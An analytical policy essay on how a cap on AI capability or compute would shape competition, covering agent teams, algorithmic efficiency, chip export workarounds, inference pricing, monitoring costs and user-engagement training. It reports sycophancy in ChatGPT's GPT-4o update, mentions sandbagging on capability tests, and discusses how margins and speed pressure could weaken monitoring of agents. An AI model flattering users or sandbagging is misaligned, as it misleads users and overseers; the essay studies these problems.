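In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) announced the first complete computer-checkable proof of the theorem, which dozens of agents had written in 11 days. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents reproducing the work two months later. They took 30 hours, according to *1 000 agents IA et 30 heures pour vérifier un théorème* (Imperatrice, 2026), so they were almost nine times as fast as the first team. The larger team also had a newer model, and a finished proof already existed, so the number of agents explains only part of the difference.

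Teams look less impressive when a single agent gets the same amount of computation. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 set-ups this way. A team with a coordinator did 80.8% better than one agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, but agents working independently did 70% worse than one agent on planning tasks, where each step depends on the one before. Adding agents also tended to lower performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that one agent usually did at least as well as a team on questions that require combining several facts.

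Much of a team's advantage therefore comes from extra computation. But a team can do that computation in parallel, which saves time on work that divides well. If a government adopted a cap because it feared that AI would speed up AI research, it would want to limit a team's ability to do 11 days' work in 30 hours.

### Specialised models

A cap on general capability might lead companies to build models that excel in one field, but there are few good measurements of how much they could gain. The nearest example is Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026), in which a general-purpose model rewrote the code of more than 30 specialised biology models in under four weeks, making them about four times as fast on average. The gain was mostly in speed, though the new code also lets scientists model larger groups of molecules on a single machine. Anthropic had earlier allowed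 up to $10,000 of computing for each target in a protein-design project. If running the biology models used that whole budget, a fourfold speed-up would reduce it to $2,500.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) offers indirect evidence from 809 models. It found that, after allowing for developer, release date and training compute, models near the top of the range used compute 41 times as efficiently as those near the bottom on a broad test of knowledge. On a maths test the gap was 186-fold, perhaps because some developers had trained specifically for maths. A company could therefore get well ahead in one subject without a bigger training run. Whether a cap should prevent that depends on the subject, since a model's unusual skill at designing viruses is much more worrying than unusual skill at contract law.

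### A ceiling that loosens every year

*Effective compute* is the compute a company actually uses, multiplied by how much more efficient its methods have become since some starting date. Suppose a law limits each training run to 10²⁶ operations, and algorithms need one third as much compute each year for the same result. After one year, a run at the ceiling achieves what 3 × 10²⁶ operations would have achieved when the law began. After two years it achieves what 9 × 10²⁶ would have. In general,

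effective compute = *C* × *g*ᵗ,

where *C* is the ceiling, *g* is the yearly gain in efficiency and *t* is the number of years. To keep effective compute constant, the regulator would have to cut the ceiling to a ninth of its original level within two years. It would also have to watch many more companies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that a training run needing 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need only about 1,000 two years later.

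Estimates of *g* differ enormously, partly because they measure different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* holds data and model size fixed. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses the falling price of running open models, so it concerns inference more than training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* relies on a 2024 study. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho gives a personal best guess that includes post-training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how fast the compute needed for a given capability level falls after someone first reaches it.

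| Estimate | Gain per year | Effective compute under a fixed ceiling after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6× | 2.6× |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3× | 9× |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2–6× | 4–36× |
| Epoch AI | 10× (80% range 2–50×) | 100× (4–2,500×) |
| MIRI | 60× | 3,600× |

All of these numbers are uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tried to estimate the gain directly, but its estimates ranged from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10, and it calls the method quite unreliable.

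The highest estimates probably exaggerate what a leader could do at the cap. A company that is behind can save a great deal of compute by training on a stronger model's answers (*distillation*), but a company at the cap has no stronger legal model to learn from. Similarly, Mertens and colleagues find that training compute explains 80 to 90% of performance differences among the best models, while better methods matter much more among weaker ones. Their data end in March 2025, so they include few reasoning models. Even so, a compute cap would probably hold back the leader for longer than it would keep followers from catching up.

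### Does progress depend on large experiments?

If better methods pay off only in ever larger training runs, a ceiling on those runs would slow algorithmic progress too. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that training had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed one innovation at a time from small models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Together, the innovations they tested this way accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

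The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved more compute at higher levels of performance. It needed about one eighth as much compute as the older design to reach a modest level and one twenty-ninth as much to reach a higher one. When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this to frontier-sized training runs, the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data together accounted for 88% of the efficiency gain they could reconstruct. They calculated that share using logarithms because such gains multiply.

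Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* works out what this could mean for policy. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew, but would have doubled only about every 13 months if compute had stayed at a small fixed amount. Over two years, the first rate multiplies effective compute by 11 and the second by less than 4. A hard ceiling on compute would then last longer than people had assumed, and governments would have less reason to restrict research on algorithms as well.

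But the evidence for this comes from tiny models, with at most 29 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and Epoch AI notes that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude in compute. Epoch also thinks better training data may account for most recent progress. A compute ceiling would not stop a company from buying better data, although a regulator could count the compute used to generate it.

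*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) is more pessimistic about compute caps. Barnett examined 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible with only eight H100 chips, or with only the total compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. He counted only the experiments in the paper that introduced each idea, which leaves out failures and later tests at larger scale.

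These findings are compatible because researchers can invent a method on eight chips and still need a huge run to test it at the frontier or get most of its benefit. A limit on the size of training runs would therefore slow progress somewhat, but a regulator should still expect better methods to loosen the limit severalfold within a few years. A limit on all research compute would slow progress more.

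### Chips designed to fit a limit

The AI industry has already built products to fit a technical limit. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that both computed faster than a set threshold and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. This covered Nvidia's A100, which exchanged data at exactly 600. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which computed just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. It then made the H800, a version of the newer H100 that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900 but kept nearly all of the H100's speed for AI work.

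A year later the government replaced the link-speed test with limits on total computing performance and on performance per unit of chip area, which ruled out both chips. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had only about 15% of the H100's computing speed but had more and faster memory and the full 900-gigabyte link. Training depends heavily on computing speed, whereas inference, or generating answers, depends more on how fast a chip can read the model from memory. The H20 was therefore much better suited to inference than to training, just as reasoning models were making inference more valuable.

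In April 2025 the government began to require a licence for the H20 as well. That summer it agreed to grant licences, and in December it said it would allow sales of the stronger H200. The government had taken a year to close the first gap and another eighteen months to close the second, and Chinese companies could legally buy the chips in the meantime.

DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s. To cope with the slower links, its engineers reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for moving data. The final training run for V3, the model underneath R1, cost an estimated $6 million or slightly less. That figure leaves out research, earlier experiments and R1's own training, but *The Institutional Scaling Law* (2026) repeats the famous claim that R1 matched OpenAI's o1 for less than $6 million. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as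 small developers did, compared with 60 times for Microsoft. DeepSeek may also have had help from distillation, which Epoch AI thinks would help explain how it caught up so quickly.

Chinese developers have since come to rely less on American chips. Zhipu trained GLM-5, released in early 2026, entirely on Huawei chips, according to *The Institutional Scaling Law*. Chinese models vary in how efficiently they use tokens. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*'s October tests, GLM-5's successor, GLM-5.3, used nearly three times as many tokens per solved programming task as Kimi K3, another Chinese model, in the same harness. It is hard to tell how much the chip limits have slowed Chinese companies because nobody can observe how they would have done with unrestricted chips.

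### What a capability test would have to measure

A ceiling on measured capability avoids many of these problems because it applies to what a system can do, however the company built it. But one overall score can hide important differences. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 on its general index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. A ceiling of 165 would have blocked Astra and allowed Fable, even though Fable scored higher on software engineering (167 to 164), which matters more for building the next model. The AI Futures Project suggests that an index for regulation might focus on risky abilities such as automating AI research. Separate ceilings for each dangerous field would also cover specialised models.

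The regulator would have to decide how much computation to allow during the test. Suppose the ceiling is 50% on a maths test, and a model scores 45% with 1 million tokens and 57% with 10 million. The token budget then determines whether the model is legal. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually reach higher scores at large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget could understate progress more each year. They recommend reporting scores over a wide range of budgets. The regulator would need to raise the top of that range as inference got cheaper, and to test models with good harnesses and in teams of agents.

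Companies can also train for public tests, which raises scores without improving the model as much on other tasks. Keeping the questions private makes both this and sandbagging harder. The regulator would also have to replace the questions periodically, because a test can't detect further improvement once models answer nearly everything correctly. Each time, it would need to run the old and new tests on the same models, or the cap could shift unintentionally.

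## Competing on price and speed

If a cap stopped companies from selling better models, the most direct way to win customers would be to sell an equally good model for less or make it respond faster. Companies already do both. A cap would probably remove much of the profit they still make despite their price cuts, leaving less money to monitor what models do.

### What it costs to serve a model

A company pays to train a model once, but every request uses chip time and electricity. The model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chips read the model's parameters from memory. Reading them usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so companies use *batching*, in which the chips read the parameters once and produce the next token for many users together.

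Suppose a machine costs 1 cent a second to run and completes 50 of these steps a second when serving one user. A million tokens then costs $200. With 100 users, each step might take twice as long, so each user gets 25 tokens a second instead of 50. But the machine produces 2,500 tokens a second in total, at $4 a million. A company can therefore sell speed by running smaller batches and charging more.

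Companies can also make the model smaller, often by distilling a larger one. Storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the memory the chips have to read, though cutting precision too far makes answers worse. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large one checks them all at once.

Developers have also trained models to reason more briefly. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a model from April 2025 used 43 million tokens to score about 27% on the FrontierMath test, while one from December 2025 used 5 million. The newer model cost more per token, but the total cost still fell by about two-thirds.

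Agents benefit most from *caching*, which means keeping the results of earlier computation. An agent that takes 50 steps and adds 2,000 tokens at each would process about 2.6 million tokens if it reread everything at each step. With a perfect cache, it would process only the 100,000 new tokens. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, notes that companies also need to send each conversation to a machine that already holds its stored results.

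Routing easy requests to a cheaper model can save as much as using a better chip. A company that sends 80% of its requests to a model that costs a tenth as much cuts its average cost by 72%, but its software must be able to tell which requests are easy. Chips improve more slowly, with performance per dollar growing by 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Some companies use chips designed for AI, such as Google's TPU, and where power is short they also care how much work a chip does per unit of electricity. Artificial Analysis, which tests models and hardware, measures how many coding agents a system can serve per megawatt while still answering fast enough.

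### How fast prices are falling

In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of maths, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In their summary, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) put the annual decline at 7- to 10-fold on games and 16- to 19-fold on maths. The cost per question of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. Epoch AI had earlier estimated declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

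The price of a given level of capability falls fastest when that level is new, by 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later, perhaps because the first company to reach it can briefly charge a premium. Under a fixed cap, companies would reach no new levels, so price cuts should continue but slow down. If the quarterly drop shrank steadily from 66% to 32% over two years, a job that cost $100 at the start would cost about 40 cents at the end. That may be too optimistic, because companies have made cheap models partly by training them on better ones, and there would be none above the cap.

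Buyers have seen much smaller savings. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that posted prices fell by only about 10% a year over 2025 and 2026 by the method statistical agencies use for software. After adjusting for quality, they fell by about half. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. Zhu's quality-adjusted figure is probably lower than Roodman's because it follows prices across the market, while Roodman looks for the cheapest model that reaches a score. Leaving out tests whose questions may have leaked into training data changes Zhu's figure by two-thirds. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that the price per token halves every 1.1 years for the cheapest models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones.

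*AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up* (Watkins, 2026) explains why a customer's bill can rise as prices fall. Each new frontier model resets the top price. OpenAI launched its first reasoning model at $60 per million tokens, the same price as GPT-3 at its debut. Agents also use far more tokens than chat, and Uber spent its whole 2026 AI budget in four months after 5,000 engineers adopted a coding agent. A binding cap would prevent many of these price resets, because the best legal model would get cheaper and no stronger model could replace it at the top price. Companies could still sell longer runs of the same model.

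Some of the price cuts may not last. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that AI companies are losing large amounts of investors' money, so the cuts may reflect subsidies as well as better technology.

### Why prices might fall to cost

*Up the Stack* (Narayanan and Kapur, August 2026) argues that the price of inference will end up close to *marginal cost*, the cost of producing one more token, so companies would make little lasting profit from selling access to models. The argument rests on Bertrand competition, a price war between sellers of identical products. Narayanan and Kapur think inference meets the conditions for it unusually well.

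| Condition | Why Narayanan and Kapur think it holds | What a cap would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| Products are alike | Three companies have stayed at the frontier with similar models, and buyers can compare them on hundreds of tests | Strengthen it, since nobody could sell a much better model |
| Sellers have similar costs | New methods spread quickly, and inference costs differ even less than training costs | Strengthen it if inference becomes a larger share of costs |
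| Any seller can serve the whole market | Inference has no local monopolies like those of railways, and chip shortages should pass | Strengthen it if chips move from training to customers |
| Prices are free and sellers do not collude | Sellers of slightly weaker models would undercut any agreement | Unclear: similar products make it easier to keep prices up without a formal deal, but more rivals make it harder |
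| Switching is cheap | Software lets customers change models with little work | Little directly, though companies would have more reason to make switching harder |

They expect the squeeze to come when companies no longer have to pay for ever larger training runs to stay competitive. A binding cap could end that need by law, years before it would otherwise have ended.

Narayanan and Kapur estimate how much companies would have to sell to make up for thin margins, but they seem to count the investment twice. They calculate that, with a net margin of 5%, recovering an investment of $4 trillion to $8 trillion over five years would take $16 trillion to $32 trillion in revenue a year. The top figure is about a quarter of the world economy. However, accountants subtract the yearly cost of chips and buildings before they arrive at net profit, so a company with a 5% net margin is already recovering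 what it spent. The calculation works only if the 5% is profit before those costs.

Their historical evidence is open to dispute too. They point to railways, electricity, telecoms and airlines (whose net margins are typically 2 to 4%) as industries that built expensive capacity and kept little of the value. Their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar thinks regulation was the main reason railways, electricity and telecoms companies earned so little. If he is right, those cases are weak evidence about AI companies that can set their own prices.

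### Reasons profits might survive

According to Narayanan and Kapur, SemiAnalysis argues that AI companies can keep high margins because computing power is scarce. In the earlier example, each customer values a capped model at 7 and costs 2 to serve. If there are 100 customers and two companies with enough chips to serve 40 each, both can sell everything at 7, and neither gains by charging less. If each can serve 80, undercutting becomes profitable, and the price can drop as low as 3.25. Below that, a company would earn more by charging 7 to the 20 customers its rival can't serve. The price falls to 2 only when each company can serve all 100 customers.

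Epoch AI wrote in November 2026 that demand for chips still exceeded supply. But the computing power of chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and a cap that moved chips from training models to serving customers would ease the shortage further.

Brand can also keep prices up. Apple avoids competing on specifications and sells products that "just work". Clients who can't judge a lawyer's work even after it's done tend to rely on reputation, and Narayanan and Kapur suggest that buyers of AI help with writing or difficult decisions may do the same. A cap would leave this advantage in place and give companies more reason to invest in it. They could also sell finished products that are harder to replace than a model.

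Nathan Lambert, whom Narayanan and Kapur cite, expects people at the frontier of knowledge work to pay large premiums for the best model while everyone else uses open models. A cap would weaken this reply more than the others, because a leader can't charge much extra for a model that is barely better. The leader could still charge these customers for faster answers or more computation on each problem.

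Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models threaten the leading companies less than they seem to, because the leaders' own models are also getting cheaper at any given level of capability. That should help the leaders keep their customers, but it helps their margins less if they have to match a rival's price.

### How quickly followers could catch up

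The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes its parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Many companies can therefore sell the same model, and none can charge much above cost. The venture capital firm a16z lists this competition among the causes of falling inference prices.

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. In cyber skills, they were six to seven months behind in October (Epoch AI's *Data Insights*). Chinese models, many of them open-weight, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months (Epoch AI). If a cap held the leaders at today's level and these delays stayed the same, open models would match them on general tests in about four months, giving buyers a much cheaper alternative. The real gaps may be larger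 than test scores indicate, though, because distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than on other work.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, ask whether cheap models catch up even without a cap. They compare a developer whose spending on training grows exponentially with one whose spending stays the same. Better chips and algorithms help both, so the cheap model's effective compute grows by a factor *a* each year and the expensive model's by a larger factor *b*. If *P*(*C*) is the performance that effective compute *C* gives, the gap after *t* years is

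*P*(*b*ᵗ*C*₀) − *P*(*a*ᵗ*C*₀).

This gap always shrinks towards zero if performance has an upper limit, such as 100% on a test. Without a limit, it closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is very slow.

Two models can get closer in how often they complete a single step while moving apart in how often they complete a long task. Suppose a cheap model fails at 20% of steps and an expensive one at 10%, and that after some years the figures are 2% and 0.2%. The difference in success rates per step has shrunk from 10 points to 1.8. But on a task of 100 steps where every step has to work, the cheap model now succeeds 13% of the time and the expensive one 82%. A customer who checks an agent's work after every step may be happy with the cheap model, while one who leaves it alone for a day would pay for the better one.

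A compute cap changes the result because the leader can no longer keep multiplying its spending. Without a cap, the gap on a scale that rises with the logarithm of compute is proportional to *t*(log *b* − log *a*), so it grows every year. Once the leader reaches the ceiling, *b* falls to *a* and the gap stops growing. It closes if followers raise their spending to the ceiling and use equally good methods. A ceiling on measured capability would also let followers catch up, but only on the abilities tested.

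If cheap models catch up with the frontier, many more people will have access to whatever dangerous abilities the cap allows. Fogelson and colleagues warn that regulation may then require either compliance from many actors or controls built into hardware.

### Chips that companies have already agreed to buy

AI companies have planned for far more computing than they use today. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, or about $40 billion a year. In a securities filing on November 2, the company disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter…* (2026). That is about 22 years of spending at the third-quarter rate.

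The companies that build data centres have made even larger commitments. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion by late October, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total covers equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items.

A cap would not cancel these contracts. If a company has agreed to pay for chips whether or not it uses them, the price of the chips no longer affects the cost of serving one more customer. Suppose serving a customer costs 2, of which 1.50 is rent on chips and 0.50 is electricity and other running costs. A company with idle chips does better to accept any price above 0.50 than to turn the customer away, even though it loses money overall at prices below 2. Something like this happened in telecoms in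 the late 1990s. Narayanan and Kapur write that capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years, prices crashed, and about $2 trillion of stock-market value disappeared.

Companies might postpone some chip deliveries or rent out chips. But rivals under the same cap would be trying to rent out theirs at the same time, so rental prices would probably fall. If the cap allowed it, a company could also use the chips for its own research. The value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use has recently been doubling about every month.

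The rest would need paying customers, and agents can use a great deal of computing. According to Epoch AI, the buildout could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper bound of nearly 2 billion agents if they run on cheap models. It is far from clear that there is useful work for so many, so companies would have a strong reason to find some.

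### Cheaper for defenders and attackers

Cheaper models would give more people access to tutoring, medical information and help with software. A charity or small company that can't afford a security expert could also have a model check its code for vulnerabilities every night.

Attackers would get the same discount. If prices fall 13-fold, someone with $1,000 to spend on fraud or hacking can make 13 times as many attempts. This matters most for crimes that depend on volume, such as sending personalised scam messages, and less where the model lacks the skill or where money isn't the criminal's main constraint. Defenders may be slower to benefit, because someone still has to fix a software flaw after it is found.

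The early evidence on cyberattacks is mildly reassuring. Epoch AI's polls with Ipsos in June and September 2026 showed no detectable increase in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident since Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. But three months is a short time, and a survey of individuals would miss most attacks on companies and governments.

A price war could also make products less reliable. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models two companies that buy access to a model and train it further on their own data, as makers of legal assistants do. If they have to compete harder on price, each earns less from a better product and may put less into that training. In the model, policies that promote competition on quality always help consumers, but policies that promote price competition help only when computing or data preparation is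 expensive, so they may stop helping as computing gets cheaper.

Faster agents leave people less time to check them. If an agent takes an hour on each task and a person needs five minutes to review the result, one reviewer can keep up with 12 agents. If the agents become four times as fast, the reviewer can keep up with only three.

Falling inference prices also make human review look expensive. If a task takes $10 of inference and $5 of review, review is a third of the cost. If the price of inference then falls 13-fold, review is 87% of the cost and becomes the obvious place to save money. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's article expects the full cost of finished work, including retries and a person's approval, to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year.

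### Monitoring on a thin margin

Companies can use software, often another AI model, to watch for misuse by customers or dangerous actions by agents. Suppose this monitoring adds 10% to the cost of serving a model. A service that costs 40 to run sells for 100 at a 60% margin and for about 42.1 at a 5% margin.

| | 60% margin | 5% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 100 | 42.1 |
| Serving cost | 40 | 40 |
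| Profit without monitoring | 60 | 2.1 |
| Cost of monitoring | 4 | 4 |
| Profit with monitoring | 56 | −1.9 |

Monitoring takes about 7% of the profit at the high margin and turns the profit into a loss at the low margin. In general, a company with margin *m* breaks even when monitoring raises its serving cost by a fraction *m*/(1 − *m*). That limit is 150% at a 60% margin and 5.3% at a 5% margin.

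The company could raise its price by 4, but customers would leave for a rival that doesn't monitor unless they valued the monitoring. A bank might pay for protection against an agent that deletes its records, but few customers would pay for monitoring against misuse that harms somebody else. If every seller had to monitor, the price could rise to 46.1 and each would keep its profit of 2.1 per customer.

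A company could also check only the riskiest fifth of requests, which would cost 0.8 and leave a profit of 1.3, but it would miss any harm in the rest. Using a smaller model as the monitor could save as much while still covering every request, if the smaller model could identify what the larger one was doing. Monitoring by AI should get cheaper along with other inference, so the 10% could stay roughly constant as prices fall, but the cost of human monitors would not fall in the same way.

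Monitoring also takes time. Suppose an agent takes two seconds per action, and a monitor needs half a second to approve each action before the agent can proceed. The checks lengthen the job by 25%. If the company cuts the agent's time to half a second per action without speeding up the monitor, the checks double the length of the job. A company competing on speed would then be tempted to let the agent act first and check afterwards, which is too late to stop a payment or a file deletion.

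## Competing for users' time and attachment

Rivals can match a price cut within days, but a chatbot that people enjoy talking to is harder to match. A company with such a chatbot may keep its users even when another service is cheaper. Companies already train their models partly on what users like and compare versions by how often people come back. This improves products in many ways, but it has also produced *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

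### How users' reactions shape a model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates ChatGPT. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes several answers to a request, a scoring system rates them, and training makes answers like the higher-rated ones more likely. The rating combines several *reward signals*, including whether an answer is correct and safe and whether users like it.

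Users show what they like by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or by choosing between two answers side by side. The Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that greater reliance on this feedback significantly raised the number of people using ChatGPT each day, and that ChatGPT asked for side-by-side choices millions of times a day.

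A company can train a second model to predict these choices. In the standard method, that model gives each answer a score *r*, and the predicted chance that a user prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being picked, and a one-point lead raises an answer's chance to 73%. If users pick the more flattering answer even slightly more than half the time, flattery earns a higher score, and the main model learns to flatter.

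How much this matters depends on the weight the company gives to users' approval. Suppose experts rate an honest answer 8 out of 10 and a flattering one 6, while users rate them 5 and 9. If users' ratings count for 30% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, at 7.1 to 6.9. At 40%, the flattering one scores higher, at 7.2 to 6.8.

The company then runs an *A/B test*, giving the most promising versions to small groups of users and comparing the groups' ratings and usage. If people return more often to one version, that counts in favour of releasing it.

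Ratings and return visits can both fail to reflect users' interests. People rate advice before they know how it turned out, so the rating measures how the answer felt. Users may return because the chatbot was useful or out of habit. OpenAI's spokesperson told the New York Times that the company tracks return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That is often true, but *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, found that how often people turn to a chatbot may be a better sign of dependence than how long each session lasts. A company that tracks daily returns instead of minutes can therefore still mistake dependence for usefulness.

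### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024. According to Schechner and colleagues, early versions that OpenAI had trained heavily on users' choices hardly improved on the company's internal tests of science and reasoning. But these versions did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where people compare two models' answers and pick a favourite. A cap based on science and reasoning tests would hardly have detected that improvement.

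In April 2025 OpenAI prepared an update that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward signal, changed how the model used memory, and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's pre-release tests generally had good results, and users in A/B tests liked the new version. None of the tests specifically measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

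Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a fuller account in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Users in the A/B test were more likely to come back daily to the winning version, known internally as HH. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that HH was too prone to prolonging conversations and validating the user. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

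OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one asked about opening a café for soggy cereal, the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI acknowledged worse effects, such as fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, then spent about a day restoring the previous version, starting on Monday. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In its second, OpenAI promised to block future launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good.

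The rollback did not end the sycophancy. OpenAI restored a version from March, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to restore an older version because it would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

In August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as less effusively agreeable. Many users found the new model cold, and some wrote as if they had lost a friend. Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* observed that people could become strongly attached to a chatbot without suffering from delusions.

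OpenAI later set a new retirement date for GPT-4o of February 13, 2026, and users protested again. By then 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used the model every day. Fortune (2026) put that at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. If the percentage refers to the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025, the number is 800,000.

The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed possible signs of heightened attachment. Neither estimate shows how many of these people would have been ill or lonely without the chatbot.

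### The code red

By October 2025, OpenAI's rivals were catching up. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In November Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's models on LM Arena, and on December 1 Sam Altman declared a "code red".

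In his memo, Altman asked for a faster and more reliable ChatGPT with more personalisation, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’* reports that he also wanted the chatbot to handle a wider range of questions. OpenAI delayed work on agents and advertising to free staff for this, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Altman also told employees to pause the video generator Sora for eight weeks.

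The memo called for "better use of user signals" and gave topping LM Arena as an example goal. Heavy use of those signals had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Altman thought the company had since dealt with the worst of this, and a spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing.

The episode supports part of the case for displaced competition. Once another company's model was as good, OpenAI moved people from longer-term projects to everyday features and treated popularity as a measure of quality. But OpenAI also kept competing to build better models. Executives released GPT-5.2 that month, overruling employees who wanted more time to improve it. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, described the code red to Fortune (2025) largely as a push to improve certain areas of the models faster.

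Under a cap, OpenAI might not have been able to respond with a stronger model and might have relied more on personality. Gemini 3 might also never have overtaken OpenAI, so there would have been no emergency. One company's behaviour in an uncapped race is not enough evidence to tell which is more likely.

A few months later, close competition pushed OpenAI toward business products instead. Fidji Simo, who leads OpenAI's products, used the phrase "code red" to describe the need to catch up with Anthropic and others in productivity tools, according to DT Next's *High-wire act*. OpenAI moved resources from the consumer market to its coding product for businesses, according to Calcalist's *Code red*.

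### What the experiments found

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran one of the first large trials of chatbot use and loneliness, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

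The chatbot's design clearly affected how long people used it. Participants given the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those given text. People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their initial levels on these measures. But participants chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Average loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks, but every group used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether chatbots caused either change.

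The March 2025 version also reported that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same time chatting. That comparison is unreliable because using voice changed how long people chatted. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises the trial as finding no significant effect of the assigned conditions.

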